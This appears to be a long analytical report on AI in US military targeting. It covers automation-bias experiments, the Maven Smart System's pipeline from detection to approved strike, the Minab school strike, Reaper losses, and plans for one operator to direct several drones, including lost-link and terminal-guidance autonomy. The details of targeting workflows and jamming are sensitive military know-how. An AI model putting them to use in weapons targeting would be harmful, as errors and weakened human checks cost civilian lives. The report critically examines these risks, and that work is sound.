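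This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that they trust the computer too little, because preferring a human source is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable, and comparing approval rates cannot show whether it is. If the remedy of giving more detail makes people readier to approve the software's targets, it helps only when those targets are right and does harm otherwise.

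*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested trainee officers in Australia with film clips. In each clip, a figure walked into view holding a rifle, a camera, a gun or a phone, and the participant decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label, like those image-recognition software draws on a screen, some had a wrong label and some had none. The first round had 54 participants. Because the clips seemed too easy, the researchers blurred them for a second round with 27 new participants.

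The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, but the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable one. For one set of blurred clips, the researchers estimated from their model that people would judge an armed figure correctly 87% of the time with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that difference was not significant.

More worryingly, participants usually shot a person holding the camera, which had an unusual shape, when that person wore military clothing and had a wrong label. In the clear clips, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision about such a figure was only 32% with the camera, compared with 94% with a rifle. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants hesitated to fire, because decisions were right 96% of the time for holding fire and 69% for shooting. Those percentages make more sense as the accuracy of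 each choice, meaning that participants were nearly always right when they held fire and often wrong when they shot. A correct label should have helped most with the camera, but participants mostly relied on what they saw.

Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. People in the robot experiments never had the chance to see a mistake, which may be one reason they deferred so much more.

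Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers may help explain which systems militaries adopt, but stated trust is a poor guide to whether someone will catch a wrong identification.

### What the experiments leave out

Neither Holbrook's team nor Kahn's tested working drone crews or anyone at the end of a long shift. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a Reaper crew may face its one important decision after ten hours of watching. Tired people might rely on the software more, or they might stop reading its messages, and we can't learn which from experiments this short.

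They also cannot measure missed alerts, the other form of automation bias. In both experiments the machine always gave an opinion when it took part, so the only such error people could make was to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their design. For a drone crew, a missed alert could be more dangerous than bad advice because there is no recommendation to question.

Another risk is that software can narrow the options before a commander sees any recommendation, so the commander does not know there was anything else to consider. This differs from automation bias as War on the Rocks (2026) describes it, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. Fielded targeting software such as the Maven Smart System makes this narrowing possible on a large scale. The experiments did not test this risk, because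 they always showed participants the whole question.

Finally, participants decided alone and could follow their own judgement, whereas a soldier may have orders to accept the software's output. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology. The Patriot units' reliance on automatic settings was partly an organisational problem, which tests of individual operators would not have revealed.

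### What reduces the bias

One popular remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals, and they suggest trying a compulsory pause or showing advice only on request. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because every participant committed to an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Answering first probably helps more when people can go back and check the evidence.

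That fits a review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite. Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get users to question a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. For a drone crew, a link from the software's label to the raw video would probably be more useful than a sentence explaining the label.

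The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a false assurance. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of good judgement, and in normal use it would be. But trusting a system more because it is described as well tested protects people only if someone has tested it honestly, under conditions like those in which they will use it.

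Better software does not remove the problem and may make it worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a thousand correct labels has little reason to check the next one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend training officers in scenarios that expose the limits of AI support. This could backfire, since their participants lost trust after one mistake, and people who learn only that the software can fail may ignore it when it is right. Trainees would need to see enough of its successes and failures to learn where it fails, for example that it confuses cameras with rifles in blurred video but rarely in clear daylight.

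## The Maven Smart System: from watching video to approving sorted targets

In the experiments on machine advice, people looked at the problem before hearing the machine's opinion, but in a modern targeting system, software goes through the images first and people look mostly at what it has marked. The US military's main system of this kind, the Maven Smart System, puts data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted messages on one map. Its users can go from a marked object to a strike order without leaving the program. Work on the system began because drones produced more video than analysts could watch.

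### More video than anyone could watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock while nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a similar backlog at a special operations task force, whose raids rose to 300 a month and brought in too many documents, hard drives and phones to manage.

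A Reaper's normal camera has a narrow view, so one screener can look at everything in it. Wide-area cameras made that impossible. The Air Force's Gorgon Stare system, which Reapers began carrying over Afghanistan in 2011, joined the pictures from several cameras to cover an area kilometres across. A research camera called ARGUS-IS produced images of 1.8 billion pixels. Showing one in full detail would take about 870 high-definition screens. Analysts could run a wide-area recording backwards from an explosion to see where a car had come from, but they could follow only a few of the vehicles in view.

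Satellites collect even more. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

### From a white dot to a targeting system

Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to go through drone video. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. Lawfare reports that this impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017. The team had algorithms in the field by the end of that year. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner.

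Project Maven is the wider programme, which includes the image-recognition software. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see and use the results. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice, shaped the platform through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles and soldiers then tried it, beginning with simulations and ending with live rounds fired at practice targets (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

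In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, a rough figure extrapolated from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones.

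### From an object to an approved strike

Image-recognition software trained on labelled pictures first searches satellite images or live drone video and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles, for example, a missile launcher. Maven adds other data about the same place, such as a radar track or an intercepted radio signal. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. The results appear on a map that also shows friendly forces. An analyst checks the label and can nominate the object as a target. The software then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it, using time, distance and fuel. Once a commander approves, a user sends the order and watches the result in the same program.

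At each step, people see less of the original evidence. The table follows a suspected launcher through the process. CSIS and Probasco describe the steps, but the table's account of what people no longer see at each one is partly inferred from how the steps fit together.

| Step | What a person sees | What has already dropped out | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | An image with a box around the object | Images and objects that the software did not flag | A false box is visible in the image; a missed launcher is not |
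| Match with other sources | The box beside a radar track or intercept | Other possible matches, and reports in unconnected systems | Times or places disagree when the analyst opens the original reports |
| Place on the map | A symbol at a location | Most of the image, and perhaps the age of the information | A new image of the place does not fit the description |
| Nominate | An entry on a ranked list | Objects that someone dismissed or ranked lower | The entry conflicts with recent images or a list of schools and hospitals |
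| Pair with a weapon | Ranked aircraft and weapons | Any doubt about whether the object is a target | A large bomb beside houses may look wrong; a mistaken target looks normal |
| Approve | The target's file and a proposed strike | Options that nobody put forward | The commander or a lawyer opens the evidence and finds a gap |

A false label is easiest to catch at the beginning, while someone is still looking at the picture. By the fifth step the software is comparing flight times and fuel, and those figures would be just as correct if the target were really a mislabelled delivery lorry. A launcher the software missed will not appear at any later step unless another source reports it.

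Maven also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to CSIS, they let users query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A mistake in a written summary may be harder to spot than a false box, because the reader has no picture to compare it with. Anthropic's Claude supplied this function, including during the war with Iran. In 2026 the company and the Pentagon had a dispute over contract terms that barred Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was still moving its classified networks off Claude.

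### How accurate is the software?

Few accuracy figures are public, and the best known are old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Probasco found that soldiers noticed the algorithms getting worse when the weather changed and asked the developers to improve them. Operators sometimes switched off an algorithm whose accuracy had dropped. This is encouraging, although such problems are easier to handle in an exercise with engineers present than in the first hours of a war.

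CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since those exercises but gives no percentages. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in the war with Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The tank figures also don't show how often the software labels a tractor or a lorry as a tank, which matters more to civilians.

Even a low rate of such errors produces many false targets when real ones are rare. As an invented example, suppose that one day's images show 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software flags 90% of the launchers and 2% of the other vehicles:

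launchers flagged: 90% of 100 = 90

other vehicles flagged: 2% of 9,900 = 198

The software has classified about 98% of the vehicles correctly, but fewer than a third of the 288 it flagged are launchers. It has also missed ten launchers.

If four analysts have an hour to check the flags, they can spend 50 seconds on each, compared with almost seven minutes in an eight-hour shift. Suppose they keep all the real launchers and reject 90% of the false flags. About 20 ordinary vehicles remain on the list with the 90 launchers, so 18% of the targets are wrong. If they reject only 70% of the false flags because they are rushed, 59 ordinary vehicles remain and 40% of the targets are wrong.

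Checking the flags against a second source can help more than extra review time. Suppose that 80% of the launchers, but only 5% of the wrongly flagged vehicles, are near a military radio signal. Keeping only the flagged vehicles near a signal leaves 72 launchers and about ten other vehicles, so 12% of the flags are wrong before anyone has looked at them. It also means missing 18 more launchers. As with the overlapping signs in the Kabul example, the benefit shrinks if both sources make the same mistakes. For example, a civilian vehicle that always parks beside a barracks will be near military signals all day.

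### Twenty people and two thousand

The most repeated claim about the system is that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published it in August 2024. The research consisted of interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and a visit to one exercise.

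Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets processed, the time each took, the share that were correct, or some mixture. The claim also compares an exercise with a war, and it is unclear whether the 20 people include the company engineers whom Probasco's team saw working beside the soldiers. The claim is good evidence that the people involved thought the system saved an enormous amount of labour, but it does not show that 20 people chose targets as accurately as 2,000 had.

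Other figures have similar limits. Kahn and colleagues repeat the comparison and add that units had cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the system's development at the corps, cited a classified study in which staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya, which was relaying The Economist. A tenfold saving is much smaller than a hundredfold one, but planning a war is a different job from running a targeting cell.

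Army leaders hoped the system would eventually support 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, each of 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else and no decision needed a second person. If two people had to check every target, each would have 36 seconds.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the military used the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In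 Focus, says the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

Kahn and colleagues cite reports that commanders received in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each check could take longer because many people can review targets at once and staff can prepare some of the list before a war begins.

On the first day, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, while Iran said 168 children had died.

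US responsibility is the best-established claim about the strike on the school in Iran. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributes the strike to a "targeting error".

Officials who took part in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller explanation, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. American databases still listed the site as military because the school's land had belonged to a compound beside a naval base. By 2017, the school appears to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but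 recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

The officials also said they were short of people and time. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm specialist reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had ended the wider programme, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Staff used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

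Erfan's title goes further than this account, in which reliance on the software was one of several failures. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but no official finding on that is public. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests Palantir saw a gap worth closing but does not prove the gap caused the strike.

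People may also have had a chance to correct the record. According to HuffPost Greece, CNN reported in July that military staff had ignored warnings about old information in the target database. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was an outsider's opinion, and even if it is right, a person can approve a target without learning that its entry is nine years out of date. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though this is not a court's verdict.

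The Pentagon's report could resolve some of this. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that it had been almost finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

If the officials' account is correct, the information that would have saved the school existed but was missing from the main database, so the mistake did not begin with a misread image. The Maven Smart System is meant to bring scattered information together. Minab is therefore a reason to connect more sources, and also a warning against assuming that someone has already connected them.

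### Earlier strikes with Maven's help

Maven was used in combat long before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019. Most of the surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm.

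The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had evidently detected a real vehicle. People decided that it was a threat, but they might not have considered it at all without the alert. A detector that misses less also gives soldiers more to judge in the same few minutes.

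Shabibi also studied American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The Intercept's version is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The timing is weak evidence against the software, because the Trump administration loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that same year and the number of strikes that Maven assisted is secret. The study is more useful as a reply to people who say that the software has already made strikes safer, since they have no better data.

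### Does a person still decide?

The case for such systems is strongest where people made mistakes because information did not reach them. At Uruzgan, the captain had neither the video nor the screeners' messages. A shared map would have shown that the vehicles were far away and moving further off. In Kabul, the strike cell did not know that the car had spent much of the day at an aid group's office, and a map label identifying the office might have raised doubts. Cukor told an interviewer that before these tools, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If the number of staff and targets stayed the same, software that collects the data would leave analysts far more time to analyse it.

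A digital system can also keep a record of who approved a strike and what evidence they had. Investigators of the Uruzgan strike could not check a crucial warning because the command post's surviving records stopped too early. A good log would help investigators check such details, although the public benefits only if the military releases what it shows.

However, commanders can also spend the time they save on more targets instead of longer checks. According to the officials, this happened on the first day in Iran. CSIS writes that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about productivity. A commander with a legal duty to verify targets may receive a file that looks complete, a ranked list of weapons and a queue of other files. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note concerns in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision-support systems worsen both automation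 bias and action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting. When a strike is one click away, commanders may start to feel that they need to justify waiting.

However, there is little direct evidence that approval has become a formality. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested suspected militants in Gaza as targets, said that reviewers had only seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. But if commanders accept weak evidence as a matter of policy, a reviewer can apply the policy carefully and still approve many wrong targets.

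Militaries could test the human check by counting how many nominated targets reviewers reject. A very low rejection rate would mean either that the nominations were excellent or that reviewers weren't really checking. To tell these apart, trainers could plant known mistakes in an exercise, such as a school still labeled as a military site, and run it at wartime speed. The results would be more informative than another comparison of staff numbers.

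Someone outside the targeting staff would have to insist on such tests, and the Pentagon has few people to do it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the department's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary argues for a compulsory pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it could have stopped the next strike based on an equally old entry. Pausing every strike in the middle of a war would also be dangerous, so it might be better to suspend only the targets that share the suspected fault, such as those nobody has compared with a recent image.

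## After the Iran losses: one person directing several aircraft

The Iran war, in which Maven helped choose American targets, also wore down the MQ-9 Reaper fleet. Commanders sent Reapers where they would not risk a crew and kept them there. Reapers made far more air-to-ground strikes in Iran than any other aircraft, according to Aviation Today. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Congress in May 2026 that "no other platform is even close to the MQ-9", Air Force Times reported. But the Reaper is slow, and the Air Force bought it for wars against enemies with few air defences. Iran had anti-aircraft missiles and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target.

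Published counts of the losses differ, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Reapers lost | When published | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | April and May 2026 | The war with Iran, up to early April |
| 28 | June 2026 | The war with Iran |
| At least 45 | June 2026 | All Middle East operations since 2017 |
| At least 45 | August 2026 | The war with Iran alone |

The first figure, 24 Reapers, appears in the May edition of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which took it from a news article of 9 April. Air Force leaders also testified on 12 May to about two dozen losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*. The Washington Times (2026) gave 28 and credited the same research service for both that number and a total of 42 aircraft of all types lost or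 damaged. The May list adds up to 42 only with 24 Reapers, so the 28 probably came from a later count. The newspaper's figure of 45 since 2017 matches those 28 plus 17 that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down. The August figure for the war with Iran is also 45, by coincidence. It comes from three unnamed US officials, and the Congressional Research Service adopted it in its October update, so it is the best current estimate.

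The Air Force had 182 Reapers in October 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. By May it had about 135, which Air Force Times compared with a long-standing minimum of 189. The drop of about 47 is much larger than the combat losses reported by then. Accidents and retirements may explain some of the gap, or the lower number may count only aircraft available to fly. If the Air Force lost another 21 after that and replaced none, it would have had about 114 left by August.

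In May the service could still maintain its 56 combat lines, the round-the-clock patrols it provides to commanders worldwide. Replacing the aircraft is harder because General Atomics has closed the production line for this model. *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (Stassis, 2026) reports that restarting the line would take two to three years.

### A cheaper aircraft in larger numbers

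The Air Force had already shelved one project for a successor in 2012, and a request to industry in 2020 led to nothing. In July 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, invited designs for a new drone. Its *Massed Modular Aircraft* (2026) calls for an aircraft that can carry 2,800 pounds to a target 2,300 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. It should fly at 200 knots or more and accept different sensors and weapons. Commanders would send many at once and expect to lose some, while the enemy used up expensive missiles shooting them down.

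The target price for the new aircraft is about $10 million each, compared with $30 million to $50 million for a Reaper. But the lower figure excludes sensors, weapons and other mission equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the Air Force's chief modernization officer, has said that a Reaper is expensive because of its sensors. A successor with a full set of cameras and radar could therefore cost far more than $10 million, and commanders might be as reluctant to lose it as they are to lose a Reaper.

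In early December 2026 the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit chose seven companies to develop designs, including General Atomics, Anduril and Shield AI. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026) reports plans for a design review in early 2027 and prototype flights in late 2028. In September an official had mentioned a prototype within a year. The December schedule is closer to the 21 months allowed in the original request.

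Niemi expects the service to field at least 180 of the aircraft. He told reporters that he wanted one operator to control several, through an interface "more like mouse clicks and keyboard as opposed to stick and throttle", according to Breaking Defense's *After ‘concerning’ losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster* (2026). Global Hawk pilots already use a mouse and keyboard, but each controls only one aircraft.

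If commanders launched 120 of the 180 aircraft to overwhelm an air defence, they would need 120 pilots at consoles at the same time if each directed one aircraft, or 30 if each directed four. An air force that already struggles to fill Reaper shifts could not easily find the extra 90 pilots for one night and then employ them for the rest of the year.

On an ordinary surveillance patrol, the saving would be much smaller. The Guardian's 2015 staffing list for one 24-hour patrol includes 123 people in the main jobs, of whom only 14 are pilots. Giving each pilot four aircraft would save about ten people per patrol, or 9%, but the patrol would still need its sensor operators, video analysts and maintainers. Larger savings would require software to analyze the video, or aircraft that carry missiles but no cameras. The Defense Innovation Unit wants the new drone to be able to carry video cameras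 and fly the Reaper's current missions, so many analysts would still be needed.

### What a person commands on a collaborative combat aircraft

The closest existing model for this way of working is the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies itself under the direction of a pilot or controller. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flight tests in 2025, and the U.S. Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026. It wants more than 150 of these aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

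In April 2026 an Air Force unit flew the YFQ-44A daily from Edwards Air Force Base without relying on engineers or test pilots to control it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the operators used a rugged laptop to load a mission plan, start the taxi and take-off, and give the aircraft tasks in flight. In July the unit practised at Creech in Nevada, home to a Reaper wing, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). A pilot in the air can also give the commands. In a test at Edwards, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

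In each case the person says what the aircraft should do, and the software works out how to fly it. A pilot might tell the aircraft to search an area ahead, and the software would choose the headings, speeds and turns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* describes aircraft meant to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with "minimal direction" from the crewed aircraft they accompany.

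Weapon release is the main exception. Before the first live shot, in July 2026, the YFQ-44A flew with an inert missile attached, and simulated tests checked whether it carried out an operator's weapon commands exactly. For the live shot, it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. According to Air Data News, a human operator authorised the shot and the aircraft completed the rest of the sequence itself. The Air Force stresses that it is keeping human oversight of weapon release, which a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons also addresses.

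The test was encouraging but narrow. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The test showed that the aircraft could receive an order to fire and carry it out beyond line of sight, but it could not show whether a fighter pilot dodging missiles would notice that an uncrewed jet had picked the wrong target.

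The software can also fail in simpler ways. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and General Atomics resumed flights about six weeks later with a software fix. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft, from competing companies, so that it can update or replace the software quickly. This should bring improvements sooner, but an update could change how the aircraft responds to a familiar command. The Global Hawk at Grand Forks crashed after a pilot and an instructor misunderstood such logic in a single aircraft, and a controller directing four could make the same mistake with all of them at once.

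### How many aircraft can one person handle?

In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can control, which they called fan-out:

number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose an aircraft can safely fly for 180 seconds without attention and each intervention takes 45 seconds. After dealing with the first aircraft, the operator has 180 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to deal with four others. The operator can therefore handle 180 ÷ 45 + 1 = 5 aircraft.

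This number is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator works without a pause, every aircraft waits its turn, and nothing unexpected happens. It drops quickly when these assumptions change.

| Situation | Time left alone | Time per intervention | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet flight | 180 seconds | 45 seconds | 5 |
| The operator spends 15 seconds recalling what each aircraft was doing | 180 seconds | 60 seconds | 4 |
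| As above, but a nearby threat means checking twice as often | 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 (2.5 rounded down) |
| A strike that needs constant attention | 0 seconds | Any | 1 |

Aircraft also have to wait when two need help at once. If requests arrive at random but with the same averages as in quiet flight, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of 56 seconds with five aircraft, even though the operator is free a fifth of the time. With three aircraft, the average wait is 21 seconds. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers almost six kilometres in 56 seconds. The delay hardly matters if the aircraft is circling over the sea, but it could be dangerous near a border or a missile battery.

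A strike causes much longer delays. If the operator concentrates on one aircraft for ten minutes, each of the other four goes unattended for at least seven minutes too long. Colleagues who take over those four must also watch their own aircraft. Suppose four operators have five aircraft each, and two aircraft find targets at the same time. Two operators each take one, which leaves the other two with nine aircraft each, when the formula allowed five at most. A unit that plans for strikes would need spare operators or fewer aircraft per operator from the start.

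### Experiments, and an earlier attempt with the Predator

In a 2007 experiment, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, performance dropped significantly on three measures, and people were less aware of what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance begins to suffer when someone is busy more than about 70% of the time.

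That threshold also lowers the answer in the example above. In the queueing model, five aircraft keep the operator busy 80% of the time and four 69%, so four would be a more sensible limit even in quiet flight. The figure of twelve missiles is consistent with this because a missile flies itself to a target and doesn't return, so nobody has to land it, save its fuel or watch its video to check for children.

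A study by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang (2005) tested tasks closer to a Reaper crew's work. Thirty-six licensed pilots flew simulated missions with one drone and with two, following a route, searching for targets and watching for system failures. An autopilot improved their navigation and left them more attention for finding targets. Sound alerts helped them notice failures and complete the route, but did not improve the target search. The results support automating the flying first, at least where the automation is reliable.

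Neither experiment tested how people perform during hours of waiting. The MIT volunteers described earlier had so little required work that the fan-out formula implies each could have supervised more than 200 vehicles. Yet their attention often wandered with only four. The formula measures how much work a person can fit in, so it is a poor guide to whether they will be paying attention when the work arrives.

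The Air Force tried a similar arrangement with the Predator in the 2000s. A modified ground station let one pilot control up to four aircraft, each with its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls instead of eight. This could work while the aircraft were travelling to their areas or circling uneventfully. But following a car through a town or preparing a strike took a pilot's full attention, and someone else had to take over the other aircraft. The practice did not become standard, and Reaper missions still have one pilot per aircraft.

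Software has improved since then, and the new aircraft should need far less attention in transit, but the difficulty with strikes remains. At Uruzgan the pilot had one aircraft and two crewmates and still did not pass on the screeners' most important objection. A pilot with three more aircraft would have had even less time to read the chat and question the crew's theory.

### When an enemy jams the link

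One person can direct several aircraft only while the communication links to them work. An enemy can jam a link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so that the aircraft cannot pick out the command. A Reaper or Global Hawk then follows its lost-link plan, such as flying home. That is sensible when a single link fails by accident, but if jamming sent home every drone in a large attack, the attack would fail even if the enemy shot none of them down.

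Designers therefore let the aircraft decide more on its own. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for the Massed Modular Aircraft to taxi, take off, land and divert to another airfield when its main links are badly degraded or blocked. Software can do these flying tasks without choosing a target. The harder problem comes when an aircraft with an approved target loses its link and its sensors show that the target has moved or that people have gathered around it. The aircraft can turn back, attack as planned or reassess the scene by itself. Turning back keeps the decision with a person but gives the enemy a reason to jam the link.

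A fighter pilot flying within sight of an uncrewed jet can control it over a short, direct radio link, which has less delay than a satellite link and is harder to jam. But the pilot also has to fly and fight, which leaves less time for each intervention.

Small attack drones in Ukraine move a decision on board in a more limited way. The pilot usually flies by video and often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind trees and buildings. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software tracks its image and steers the drone into it. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at 70–80%, compared with 10–20% for those flown by hand. These are estimates from wartime users and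 developers, and a controlled trial might find a smaller gain.

With terminal guidance, a drone steers itself through the last part of its flight. A person still chooses the target, but may lose the chance to change the decision. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. If the link has gone and a civilian steps out of the target vehicle in that time, nobody can turn the drone away, whereas a Reaper's sensor operator can steer a laser-guided missile off its target. However, terminal guidance gives cheap drones an ability that many ordinary, more expensive missiles have had for decades, including the AIM-120, which uses its own radar.

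To address the same problem, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called REMA to build an add-on that would let commercial and small military drones continue a mission on their own, with new software each month (DARPA, 2023). The more of the mission a drone can complete alone, the more its operator has to decide before take-off, when less is known about what the drone will find.

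### Commander or bystander?

Supporters of the new aircraft say that the pilot becomes a commander. They argue that a person who no longer has to hold a height or aim a camera can think about the whole operation, just as a squadron leader gives each pilot a task without touching the controls of their aircraft. Good evidence supports part of this claim. In the 2005 experiment, the autopilot freed the pilots to find more targets, and directing an aircraft by mouse avoids the Reaper's lever mistakes.

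However, a squadron leader's pilots can say that an order makes no sense, much as the lawyer at Kandahar objected to the Uruzgan strike. Software can warn of low fuel or a lost sensor, but it will flag a doubtful target only if its designers anticipated that kind of doubt. Replacing three pilots with software also removes three people who might have noticed something wrong in the video.

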